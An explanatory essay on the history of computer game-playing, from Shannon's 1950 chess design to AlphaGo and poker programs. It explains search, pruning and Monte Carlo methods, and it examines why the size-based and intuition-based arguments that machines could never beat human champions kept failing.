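# Why arguments that machines could not beat humans at games kept failing

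## The games, the dates and the kinds of claim

Computer programs now play chess, Go, checkers, poker and most other well-known games of skill better than the best human players do. Work on them began around 1950, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a design for a chess program. A year later the British mathematician Alan Turing worked through a chess algorithm by hand, because he had no machine to run it on, and the algorithm lost to a weak player. Over the following decades strong players, philosophers and a fair number of computer scientists gave reasons why machines would not beat the best humans. Some thought that chess required intuition, or that Go had too many positions. Others thought that winning at poker required a sense of the person across the table.

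Games suited this contest because their rules fix which moves are legal and who has won, leaving little room for dispute. The computer scientist Nathan Sturtevant, in *Artificial Intelligence*, his lecture slides on game-playing programs, notes that games are well defined, well known and measurable, and that around 1950 many people still thought of playing them as a creative activity closed to machines. Human players are also already ranked by championships and titles, and in chess every serious player has a numerical rating. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the checkers project Chinook at the University of Alberta, told Andrew Wagner (2017), for *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games*, that games offer "a nice, simple controlled environment" for ideas that researchers can later scale up.

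People still have to set the conditions of a match, and those conditions matter. When the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik played the program Deep Fritz in 2006, he could see its stored opening moves on a monitor until it stopped using them, as ChessBase (2006) reported from the hall. Michael Adams had no copy of the chess machine Hydra to practise against before he played it in 2005.

### The basic terms, in noughts and crosses

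Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate all the vocabulary. X has nine squares to choose from, then O has eight, and so on. One move by one player is a *ply*, so a game lasts at most nine ply. The *game tree* is all the sequences of moves that can follow from a position. From the empty board, it contains 255,168 complete games if play stops as soon as someone has three in a row. The *branching factor* is the average number of legal moves per turn. In a game that fills the board, it is (9 + 8 + … + 1) / 9, or 5.

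A computer can work through that whole tree. It marks every finished game as a win, a loss or a draw for X, then works backwards. If X is to move, the position gets the best mark for X among the positions one move away; if O is to move, it gets the worst. The empty board ends up marked as a draw, which is the result of perfect play. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) date the first program to master the game, written by a PhD candidate, to 1952.

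Larger games do not allow this. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Wagner that a chess player has about 40 possible moves each turn, which gives 1,600 continuations after one move by each side and more than 2.5 million after two. So a chess program looks a limited number of ply ahead and then applies an *evaluation function*, a rule or network that scores a position without playing it to the end. A simple one for noughts and crosses counts the lines still open to X and subtracts those open to O. An opening X in the centre scores 8 − 4 = 4, a corner scores 3, and the middle of an edge scores 2. These scores are useful but slightly wrong, since all nine openings lead to a draw with perfect play.

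A programmer can write the evaluation function by hand or let the program develop it through *self-play*, in which the program improves by playing against copies of itself. It might begin with random moves and raise the scores of positions that tended to come before a win.

Two more terms matter most in games with hidden information, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates them. An *equilibrium strategy* is a way of playing that no opponent can gain by countering, even one who knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each throw at random with equal probability. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy does not lose on average. *Exploiting an opponent* means leaving equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. Against someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always throwing paper wins half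 the rounds and loses a quarter, but it loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

### The milestones

A *milestone* is the first public result in which a machine beat top human players under fair, stated conditions. The table also includes several well-known results that do not quite meet this definition, because people often cite them as milestones.

| Year | Game | System | Opponent | Score | What the result did not show |
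|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Backgammon | BKG 9.8 | Luigi Villa, world champion | 7–1 in points | Better play: the program chose worse moves than Villa and had better dice |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew ill | That Chinook could win a match against Tinsley |
| 1997 (May) | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3.5–2.5 | Reliable superiority |
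| 1997 (August) | Othello | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami, world champion | 6–0 | The outcome of perfect play |
| 1998 | Backgammon | TD-Gammon 3.0 | Malcolm Davis, world champion | Lost by 8 points over 100 games | Which side was stronger |
| 1998 | Scrabble | Maven | Adam Logan, a leading North American player | 9–5 | How much came from choosing well and how much from a perfect memory for words |
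| 2008 | Limit poker, two players | Polaris | A team of specialists | Won the match | Strength at no-limit, the more popular form |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!* (television quiz) | Watson | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Better knowledge, since Watson was also faster on the buzzer |
| 2015 | Limit poker, two players | Cepheus | None: a computed strategy | Essentially solved | Anything about other forms of poker |
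| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, among the strongest players of the preceding decade | 4–1 | Freedom from exploitable weaknesses |
| 2017 | No-limit poker, two players | Libratus | Four leading professionals | Ahead after 120,000 hands | Strength against several opponents at once |
| 2019 | No-limit poker, six players | Pluribus | Professionals, five at a table | Ahead after 10,000 hands | That its strategy was an equilibrium |
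| 2019 | StarCraft II (real-time war game) | AlphaStar | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional | 5–0, then lost a live game | Victory on equal terms: in the 5–0 series it could see more of the map at once than a human |
| 2019 | Dota 2 (five-a-side battle game) | OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | 2–0 | Strength at the full game: the match used 17 of more than 100 characters |
| 2022 | Diplomacy (seven-player negotiation game) | Cicero | Players in an online league | More than double the average human score over 40 games | Superiority over the best players |
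| 2022 | Stratego (board game with concealed pieces) | DeepNash | Expert players online | Won 42 of 50 games | Superiority over the very best players |
| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, a multiple world champion | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Results against opponents who had studied it at length |

Chinook became world checkers champion in 1994, but that date is misleading because it won the title by resignation. Tinsley had beaten Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In their rematch in Boston in August 1994, they drew all six games they played before Tinsley resigned the match and the title for health reasons; doctors found cancer a week later. Don Lafferty then challenged Chinook, and they drew the match with one win each and 18 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Schaeffer told Wagner that Chinook was the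 first program to reach superhuman ability at a game people normally play. That soon became a fair description, but Chinook's 26 championship games in 1994, of which it won one and lost one, do not establish it on their own. Chinook beat Lafferty in 1995 with one win and 31 draws, according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Chinook*, and it never lost a game after 1994.

Limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has two possible dates. The better-known is 2015, the year of Cepheus, but that result did not depend on beating anyone. A milestone in the strict sense had come in 2008, when Polaris, another Alberta program, beat a team of two-player specialists after a narrow loss the year before. Backgammon has no clear date, because dice decide so much over a short match that the winner may not be the better player. After BKG 9.8 beat Villa in 1979, Hans Berliner, who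 wrote the program, went through its moves and judged Villa the better player. The program had missed the best play in 8 of 73 positions where it had a real choice. In 1998 TD-Gammon narrowly lost a match, but its author and its opponent both analysed the games afterwards and thought the program might well have played better.

### Winning a match, being better, solving the game

A program is *superhuman* when it is reliably stronger than the best human players. Winning one match against them is not enough, and in chess a program did that years before programs became superhuman.

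IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history of the project, describes the 1997 match as the first in which a computer beat a reigning world champion under standard tournament time controls. The machine won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were drawn. If two equally strong players drew three of six games, one of them would have to win more of the other three, and each would be equally likely to do so. Evenly matched players therefore often produce a score like Deep Blue's. Details of the games also suggest that the two were closely matched. According to Sturtevant, Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that could still be saved, and Deep Blue lost the first from a drawn position because of a bug. IBM then retired the machine, so nobody could repeat the match.

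The next two matches were drawn. Kramnik and Deep Fritz finished 4–4 in Bahrain in October 2002, and TIME (2002) reported that the question of who played better chess was still unresolved. Kasparov and Deep Junior finished 3–3 in February 2003, as FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) records game by game. Over the three matches from 1997 to 2003, the machines scored 10.5 points out of 20.

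In June 2005 Hydra beat Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5.5 to 0.5. If the two had been equal, the machine would have won all five decisive games about one time in 32. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) collected reactions to the match. The statistician Jeff Sonas warned against reading too much into six games, and estimated Hydra's performance at about 2850 on his own rating scale, against 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997 and far below the 3000 that others expected to see in print. The chess writer Mig Greengard thought Adams was badly prepared, but noted that a strong human had lost repeatedly without blundering, which counted for more than the score. That November three programs beat three former world champions 8–4 in Bilbao, although one of the champions, Ruslan Ponomariov, won a game against Fritz, as ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) recounts. In late 2006 Deep Fritz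 beat Kramnik, then the reigning champion, 4–2 in Bonn, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reported.

These last three matches gave the machines 17.5 points out of 24, or 73 per cent, up from 52.5 per cent. Some of the rise comes from weaker opposition, since Adams and the players in Bilbao were not quite as strong as Kasparov. Kramnik was as strong, or nearly so, and the program that beat him ran on a personal computer and examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Reliable superiority in chess therefore dates from about 2005 or 2006, eight or nine years after the famous match. Forecasts about "beating the world champion" and forecasts about "being better than any human" need to be scored against different dates.

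Solving a game is an even stronger result. A game is solved when the outcome of perfect play is known, which in practice usually means that a program can achieve that outcome against anyone. Programs play chess better than any human, but chess remains unsolved. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Schaeffer's group ran dozens of computers on the problem almost continuously from 1989 until 2007, when *Checkers Is Solved* reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chinook had taken the title thirteen years earlier.

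For poker the standard has to be statistical, because chance affects every hand. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, call the two-player limit game "essentially weakly solved". *Weakly* means that they have a strategy for playing from the start of the game, but not necessarily the best move in every position that could arise. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling explained *essentially* with the example of a flawless opponent who knows how to do the most damage to the program and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million or so hands, the opponent still could not be 95 per cent sure of being ahead.

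People have also overrated machines by confusing these three achievements. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM, won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM advertised as one of the country's foremost players. Nealey won the rematch and champions beat the program easily in 1966, but Sturtevant has collected several later statements, in *Science News*, *Omni* and elsewhere, that computers were unbeatable at checkers. The last of them date from around 1980, when Tinsley was still far better than any program.

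### Three kinds of claim

Predictions that machines would fail at a game come in three kinds: "never", "not before year Y" and "not by this method". They often sound alike, and the same person may switch between them within a paragraph.

The claim that a machine would never win is the boldest kind, and one counterexample refutes it. It was a respectable position for a long time. At a 1984 conference of the ACM, the main American society for computing, specialists on one panel still disagreed about whether the world's best chess player would ever lose to a machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Deep Blue's win thirteen years later proved the doubters wrong, regardless of how the machine worked.

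A forecast that machines will not win before a given year can be right, and if it is wrong, the error can be measured. Silver and Hassabis reported that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a program to beat an elite Go professional, but by then their own program had already beaten the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. Optimists' forecasts can be tested the same way. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years, but the proof came 32 years after that deadline.

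A claim that a particular method cannot beat humans at a game can remain true after a machine wins by another method. For decades programmers said that the brute-force search used in chess programs would not work in Go, and Silver and Hassabis, whose program AlphaGo beat the professionals, agreed. AlphaGo did search, but it used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions. The doubters were right about brute force, but anyone who concluded from this that machines could not win was also assuming that no other method existed.

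### The common form of the arguments

Most of the "never" claims, and many of the long-dated ones, share a structure:

1. Humans play game G well by using ability X.
2. Machines lack X.
3. So machines cannot beat the best humans at G.

X might be intuition, creativity, a feel for the opponent, or general knowledge of the world. The first two statements were often true, or at least reasonable, when people made them. But the conclusion follows only with a *necessity premise*, the often unstated assumption that a task can be done only by the ability humans use for it. A few days after Deep Blue's win, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, mocked a similar assumption by comparing it to denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

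Chess disproved the premise that a machine needed human-style intuition or understanding to win. Campbell told Wagner that human players consider a small number of moves and have good intuition about which ones to examine. His team could not reproduce that intuition, so it built a very thorough search instead. *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player*, a 2005 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, agreed with the sceptics that every attempt to give a chess program human-style understanding had failed. The programs won anyway, both in sharp positions, where everybody expected calculation to help, and, to general surprise, in slow, strategic positions that seemed to require judgment.

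The argument can also fail at its second statement, when machines acquire X. People tended to state "machines lack X" as a fact about machines as such, when it was an observation about the machines of a given year. Go looks like a case of this kind. Silver and Hassabis described it as a game that people play mainly by intuition and feel, and their value network judges who is likely to win from the position alone, without playing on. The machine acquired intuition if the word means quick, accurate judgment that the player cannot put into words, but did without it if the word means a human experience of the board. Othello raised the same difficulty in 1997. Logistello tuned some 1.5 million parameters on millions of positions, mostly from its own games, and Sturtevant calls the result a knowledgeable program whose knowledge nobody understands. In both games the conclusion fails on either reading,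 because the machine won.

The evidence for the necessity premise was always thin. Until the last decades of the twentieth century, every strong player of these games was human, so every strong player used human abilities. Evidence from only one kind of player could show that X was enough to play well, but not that X was required.

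## The argument from too many positions

A common argument was that machines could not play well because they could not examine every way a game might continue, and so could not know which move was best. The number of continuations multiplies with every move, so within a few moves there are more than any computer can examine. Shannon estimated in 1950 that in chess a pair of moves, one by each side, can be played in about 1,000 ways and that a typical game lasts about 40 pairs, which gives about 10¹²⁰ possible games.

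In *Chess and Computers*, the chess historian Edward Winter reprints a forecast along these lines from a 1963 book by I.A. Horowitz and P.L. Rothenberg. They had no doubt that a machine would one day play skilfully, but they expected humans to keep the world championship "for centuries to come" unless somebody built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". They were wrong about how soon computers would become fast enough. Deep Blue, which was such a machine, arrived 34 years later.

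After Deep Blue's win, the argument moved to Go. Eleven weeks after the match, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted David Fotland, who had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest Go programs: "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go." Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, guessed in the same article that a machine might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go.

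### The 1997 arithmetic and alpha-beta pruning

The article supported Fotland with a calculation. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a Go player about 200. Looking fourteen plies ahead, or seven moves by each side, therefore means 35¹⁴ positions in chess, about 4 × 10²¹, and 200¹⁴ in Go, about 1.6 × 10³². (The article called this seven plies, and the newspaper corrected its definition of the word two weeks later.)

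No chess program examines all 4 × 10²¹ positions, because *alpha-beta pruning* lets it skip moves that cannot affect its decision. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it with a score of 3 after the opponent's best reply. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it with a score of 2. The program can drop B without examining the other replies, because the opponent can already hold B to 2 and a better reply would only lower that score.

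The saving grows with depth. To reject a bad move, the program needs only one good reply by the opponent. It must check all of its own answers to that reply, since any of them might rescue the move, but it again needs only one good reply to each. So on every second ply it looks at one move instead of 35. Over fourteen plies, the number of positions is multiplied by 35 only seven times, which gives 35⁷, the square root of the full 35¹⁴. Confirming the score of the best move takes a similar effort with the roles reversed, so the exact minimum is just under twice 35⁷, but the 1997 calculation left out this factor of two.

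The program gets the full saving only if it tries the best move first at every point, and it saves nothing if it always tries the worst move first. Programs come close to the best order by trying captures early and by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, using each round to order the moves for the next. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the result at about six moves per ply in chess, down from between 30 and 40.

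After pruning, a chess search has to examine 35⁷ positions, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰, which takes a little over five minutes at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second. A Go search has to examine 200⁷ positions, or 1.28 × 10¹⁶, which takes two years at the same speed. The New York Times rounded the Go figure down to 10¹⁶ and arrived at a year and a half for a single move. A computer would have to be about 350,000 times faster to finish the two-year search in three minutes. If speeds doubled every two years, computers would become that fast in about 2034.

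### What Deep Blue did

Deep Blue did not search the whole chess tree either. IBM's engineers reported that in the 1997 match it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That would not quite have covered seven plies without pruning, but pruning let the machine search to a uniform depth of 12.2 plies on average.

One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to 29 others, which searched a little further. Those passed their positions to 480 specially built chess chips, which searched the last four or five plies and scored the resulting positions. The engineers knew that strong players calculate some lines much further than any uniform search could reach, so they gave a line credit each time a move left the opponent with only one or two sensible replies. Once a line had enough credit, the machine searched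 it more deeply, in some cases to about 40 plies. To make time for these deeper searches, the team gave up roughly two plies of uniform depth.

At the end of each line of moves, a Deep Blue chip scored the position using about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others were subtler. For example, a rook is normally worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, but Deep Blue gave it about half that bonus if the pawn in front of it could clear the file by capturing an enemy pawn. The engineers considered this feature critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

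Over a whole game the machine examined perhaps 10¹² of the about 10¹²³ positions in the game tree. It could not search the whole tree, as the sceptics had said, but it beat the champion because scoring positions twelve plies ahead was an adequate substitute for searching the rest of the game.

Programmers had argued for years about whether search depth or the scoring of positions mattered more. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a world championship play-off in which the chess machine Belle convincingly beat Chaos, a more selective program that examined fewer moves, and takes this as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that his team also emphasised speed at first and that he wanted to see what a machine like Belle would do if it ran a thousand times faster.

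According to Regan, two groups with roots at Carnegie Mellon University made opposite forecasts in 1990. Hans Berliner's group concluded that searching deeper without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines extended beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human's. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts.

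Deep Blue's improvement between its 1996 defeat and its 1997 victory is a cleaner test, because the machine and the opponent were largely the same. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, credited the victory to "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata instead credited chess knowledge for most of the improvement since 1996. They reasoned that the machine's speed had doubled, but each further ply multiplied its work by four or five, so the doubling added at most about half a ply. Grandmasters had also noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

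IBM's engineers had judged the 1996 search good enough and spent the vast majority of the following year on the evaluation function, which strongly supports Simon and Munakata. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, also thought the biggest gains were in the evaluation function, though they noted that they had only six games to go on. Seirawan may have been right too, since he was explaining how a computer could beat Kasparov at all, and Simon and Munakata were explaining why this one did better than it had the year before. Deep Blue would probably have lost with the same 8,000 features and only a four-ply search.

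Later programmers shrank the tree further. They searched unpromising moves less deeply, and they skipped lines in which a player would still be winning after giving the opponent a free move. Both shortcuts can miss something, but Regan reports that the first alone can bring the effective number of moves per ply below two. At two moves per ply, Deep Blue's 23 billion positions would reach 34 plies. In one experiment he cites, a chess program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster.

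### Go had a second problem

A computer of Deep Blue's speed would need a year and a half per move to search Go as deeply as chess. In three minutes, with ideal pruning, it could search about nine plies in Go, against nearly fourteen in chess. That is a serious handicap, but chess programs had played well at such depths. Belle, which its builder Ken Thompson tested at single-digit depths, earned a master's rating in the early 1980s. Yet in 1997, according to Hut, a person with a few months' practice could beat every Go program. A five-ply difference does not seem enough to explain why Go programs were so weak.

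The other difficulty was scoring the positions at the end of the search, since searching deeper does not help much if the program cannot tell which positions are good. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and The New York Times pointed out that even counting each side's territory reveals little, because a single stone can turn a large, solid-looking group into a captured one.

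Rémi Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), observed that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves per turn. If size had been the obstacle, the methods that worked in chess should have worked on that board too, but they did not produce a program stronger than experienced humans. Much of Go's difficulty for computers therefore came from the lack of a good evaluation function, and people who blamed the size of the tree were often wrong about why programs played it badly.

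### Sampling the tree

Fotland saw one alternative to brute force: a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised some 1,100 patterns of stones and seriously considered only five or ten of the 200 or so moves available. The method that moved computer Go forward after 2006 was neither brute force nor an imitation of people. *Monte Carlo tree search* estimates how good a position is by playing many random games from it. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe it as four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out:

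1. Starting from the current position, it follows the part of the tree it has already built, favouring moves that have done well, until it reaches the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through on the way.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

If the program wins 73 per cent of random games after move A and 54 per cent after move B, A looks better. After these games, it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 are stronger evidence than 7 out of 10.

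Judging a position by playing random games from it avoids the evaluation problem, since the program needs to know only the rules and who has won a finished game. A thousand random games measure the winning rate to within about three percentage points whether the position has 10²⁰ continuations or 10³⁰⁰, much as a poll of a thousand voters is equally accurate in a small country and a large one.

However, random games measure the result of random play. If the opponent has a single strong reply among 200, random moves will rarely find it. Coulom's paper dealt with this by giving each move a share of the games according to its chance of being better than the current favourite. The share never fell to zero, so a move that looked bad at first could recover if the program later found a strong follow-up. Coulom also had to decide how to combine the results of the available moves into a score for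 the position. Averaging them underrates the position, since the player would choose the best move, but taking the best result overrates it, since after a few games the leading move is probably just the luckiest. His formula started near the average and shifted towards the best move as games accumulated.

On the 9×9 board, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone did better against the established program GNU Go when it had more time, winning 25 per cent of games with four minutes per game, 32 per cent with eight and 36 per cent with sixteen. It was still the weaker program and tended to lose through long tactical sequences. It went on to win the 9×9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad.

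Coulom himself accepted the size argument for the full 19×19 board, writing that searching it with a single tree "does not seem reasonable". Programs using his approach were soon doing it. By 2010 they had reached the first amateur master grade, and in March 2012 the program Zen beat a top-ranked professional who had given it a four-stone handicap. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still described programs as far weaker than the best humans. AlphaGo closed the gap in 2016 by adding neural networks to the same kind of search.

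### Size against date

If a game's size determines how long humans can keep beating machines at it, machines should have won at larger games later. Tsan-sheng Hsu's *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024) lists the sizes of many board games, eleven of which have a usable date. The tree sizes below are Hsu's estimates of how many positions a program would have to visit to prove the result of perfect play, which is fewer than the full game tree contains. For five games, the date is when the game was solved, because Hsu gives no earlier match against a champion. The last row, for poker, is a separate calculation.

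| Game | Search tree | Legal positions | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 10²¹ | 10¹⁴ | 1988 | Solution |
| Checkers | 10³¹ | 10²¹ | 1994 | Chinook took the world title |
| Awari (African counting game) | 10³² | 10¹² | 2002 | Solution |
| Qubic (4×4×4 noughts and crosses) | 10³⁴ | 10³⁰ | 1980 | Solution |
| Nine Men's Morris | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1995 | Solution |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | 10²⁸ | 1997 | Logistello beat the world champion |
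| Go-Moku (five in a row) | 10⁷⁰ | 10¹⁰⁵ | 1995 | Solution |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 10⁴⁶ | 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| Chinese chess | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁸ | 2007 | Programs reached a high professional grade |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 10²²⁶ | 10⁷¹ | 2012 | A program beat a former champion, aged 68 |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | 10¹⁷² | 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| Limit poker, two players | 10¹⁷ | – | 2008 | Polaris beat a team of specialists |

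The rank correlation between a game's size and the date machines beat humans at it is 1 if machines always won later at larger games and 0 if size and date were unrelated. It is 0.99 for the six board games dated by a program's strength against humans, counting the two 1997 results as a tie. Six games are a very small sample, and the dates for Chinese chess and shogi are uncertain. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues still rated shogi programs no higher than strong professionals, so shogi may belong after Go, which would lower the correlation to 0.93.

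Adding the five solved games lowers it to 0.79. Their dates are less informative, since a program may have beaten everyone long before anybody solved the game, as Chinook did. Awari causes most of the drop, because it has the third-smallest tree but the fourth-latest date.

The number of legal positions correlates less well, at 0.50 over the same eleven games. Go-Moku has far more positions than chess, but Victor Allis solved it two years before Deep Blue's victory. A player who threatens to complete five in a row leaves the opponent almost no choice of reply, so a program can follow long chains of threats while considering very few alternatives. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) similarly concluded that, for solving games, the size of the tree matters more than the number of positions.

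Among open board games, then, size was a good guide to the order in which machines beat humans. One reason is that for most of this period programmers used the same basic method, search with an evaluation function, and having more moves available in each position reduces how far ahead a program can search.

Poker does not fit the pattern. In two-player limit hold'em there are 1,326 possible hands for one player, 1,225 for the other, 17,296 sets of three shared cards, 45 possible fourth cards and 44 possible fifth cards, which makes 5.6 × 10¹³ deals. The betting limits allow 5,670 different decision points in the final round. Multiplying the two gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the whole tree, some 3,000 times smaller than Hsu's figure for Connect Four. Yet Polaris beat the specialists twenty years after Connect Four was solved and eleven years after Deep Blue. Adding poker to the eleven games reduces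 the correlation from 0.79 to 0.53.

Poker is hard because of the hidden cards. Size may still have mattered within poker. No-limit allows many more bet sizes than limit, so its game tree is much larger, and machines took nine years longer to beat humans at it. Size seems useful for comparing games of the same kind, but much less useful for comparing games that are hard for different reasons.

### Why size never implied impossibility

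The game tree is the same size for humans and machines. If 10¹²³ positions made good chess impossible, they would make it impossible for Kasparov too, who looked at far fewer positions than any computer. Simon and Munakata estimated that humans almost certainly examine no more than 1,000 branches per move. To rule out only machines, the argument must also assume that a machine can play well only by searching exhaustively. The arguments from human ability also rest on a claim about what good play requires, but this claim ties machines to a method that humans do not use.

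Some enormous games are easy. In one, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of a million, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are more than 10²⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to play it, but the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. A game's difficulty depends on whether it has regularities that a player can use, and the number of ways to play it doesn't show whether it does.

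Mathematicians have used complexity theory to prove that perfect play in chess, checkers and Go is formally hard on boards of growing size. For chess without a limit on the length of games, the computing time any method needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. But Regan notes that such results do not determine how hard the ordinary 8×8 game is. They also concern perfect play, which Deep Blue did not need to beat Kasparov.

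## The argument from intuition

Strong players find good moves while looking at far fewer positions than a computer does, and most of them attribute this to intuition. Some champions and philosophers concluded that a machine could not play as well as a master because it had no intuition or imagination. The chess master David Levy, who spent decades forecasting results in computer games, thought the difficulty for programmers was that expert Go players could not explain what they saw on the board, so nobody could write it into a program.

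### Chess as an art

In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine, according to a report that Winter reprints. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, argued that a machine could not play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy.

Garry Kasparov took a similar view in 1989, when the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* asked him whether a computer would one day be world champion. Computers had by then beaten two leading grandmasters, Bent Larsen and Lajos Portisch. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview in his place.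 Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Both champions assumed that a player needs imagination to win. The comparison with music hides that assumption, because people judge whether music is good, but a chess player can win under the rules with moves that nobody admires. Soon after the interview, Bob Meadley, one of Winter's readers, pointed out that some champions had been dull and asked why a program could not be sound without being original.

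Bobby Fischer disagreed with Smyslov and Kasparov. In 1968 he told the readers of *Boys' Life* that a computer could eventually become champion, since that could hardly be as difficult as putting a man on the moon. He also said he hoped not to live to see it. Smyslov later changed his mind. In 2004, after a computer had found one mistake after another in a game he had considered among his best, he said that the computer could now outdo anyone.

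### Dreyfus on what a player notices

Smyslov and Kasparov did not explain why a machine could not have intuition, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He began with a difficulty that AI researchers accepted. A chess program could not examine every continuation, so it needed rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, for discarding moves. Every heuristic so far had either thrown out some good moves or left too many to examine. Herbert Simon believed that masters unconsciously used better heuristics, which researchers could discover by having masters think aloud.

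Dreyfus examined one of the transcripts that Simon had published. The player begins by noticing that an opponent's rook is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and accepted that computers could do it, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook in the first place. He said the player had "zeroed in" on it. The player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders, because Simon and his collaborators had estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, and this player needed many of those to work out what to do about the rook.

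Dreyfus explained zeroing in by what he called *fringe consciousness*, a dim awareness of things a person is not attending to. Someone may notice a ticking clock only when it stops, and the front of a house looks thicker than a façade to a person who knows the rooms behind it. In the same way, cues from all over a chessboard can make one area look promising or dangerous without the player considering them one by one.

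Simon could reply that the player does count out, but quickly and unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that if unconscious counting works so well, the player has no reason to stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, when he could wait for the best move to come to mind. If it works badly, he gains nothing by switching to a conscious version of the same process. The argument makes it plausible that noticing and calculating are different processes, but it does not show that a computer could not do the noticing.

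Dreyfus relied on an argument about definitions. To score a position, a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on questions such as whether a less valuable piece defends it, whether capturing it uncovers a check, and whether a forced mate follows. Some of those questions depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition short, the program will play crudely, and if he includes every dependency, it will go into a loop. Human players avoid both problems because they make the definition only as precise as the position requires. Dreyfus called this ability *ambiguity tolerance* and thought that digital computers lacked it by definition, since they work on discrete, unambiguous data.

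### What he predicted, and the game against Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He was describing the programs of the time, though he is often remembered as saying that computers would never play good chess. He was checking Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he was right to doubt it. He did not say that no computer would ever beat a champion, and he even thought that a player who could have a machine do the counting out would be a formidable opponent.

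Dreyfus did make broader claims that together amount to a forecast that chess programs would not get much better. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in one where digital computers could make only limited progress, because these games required "global intuition" as well as counting out. He thought significant developments in that area would have to wait for a different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He also wrote that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

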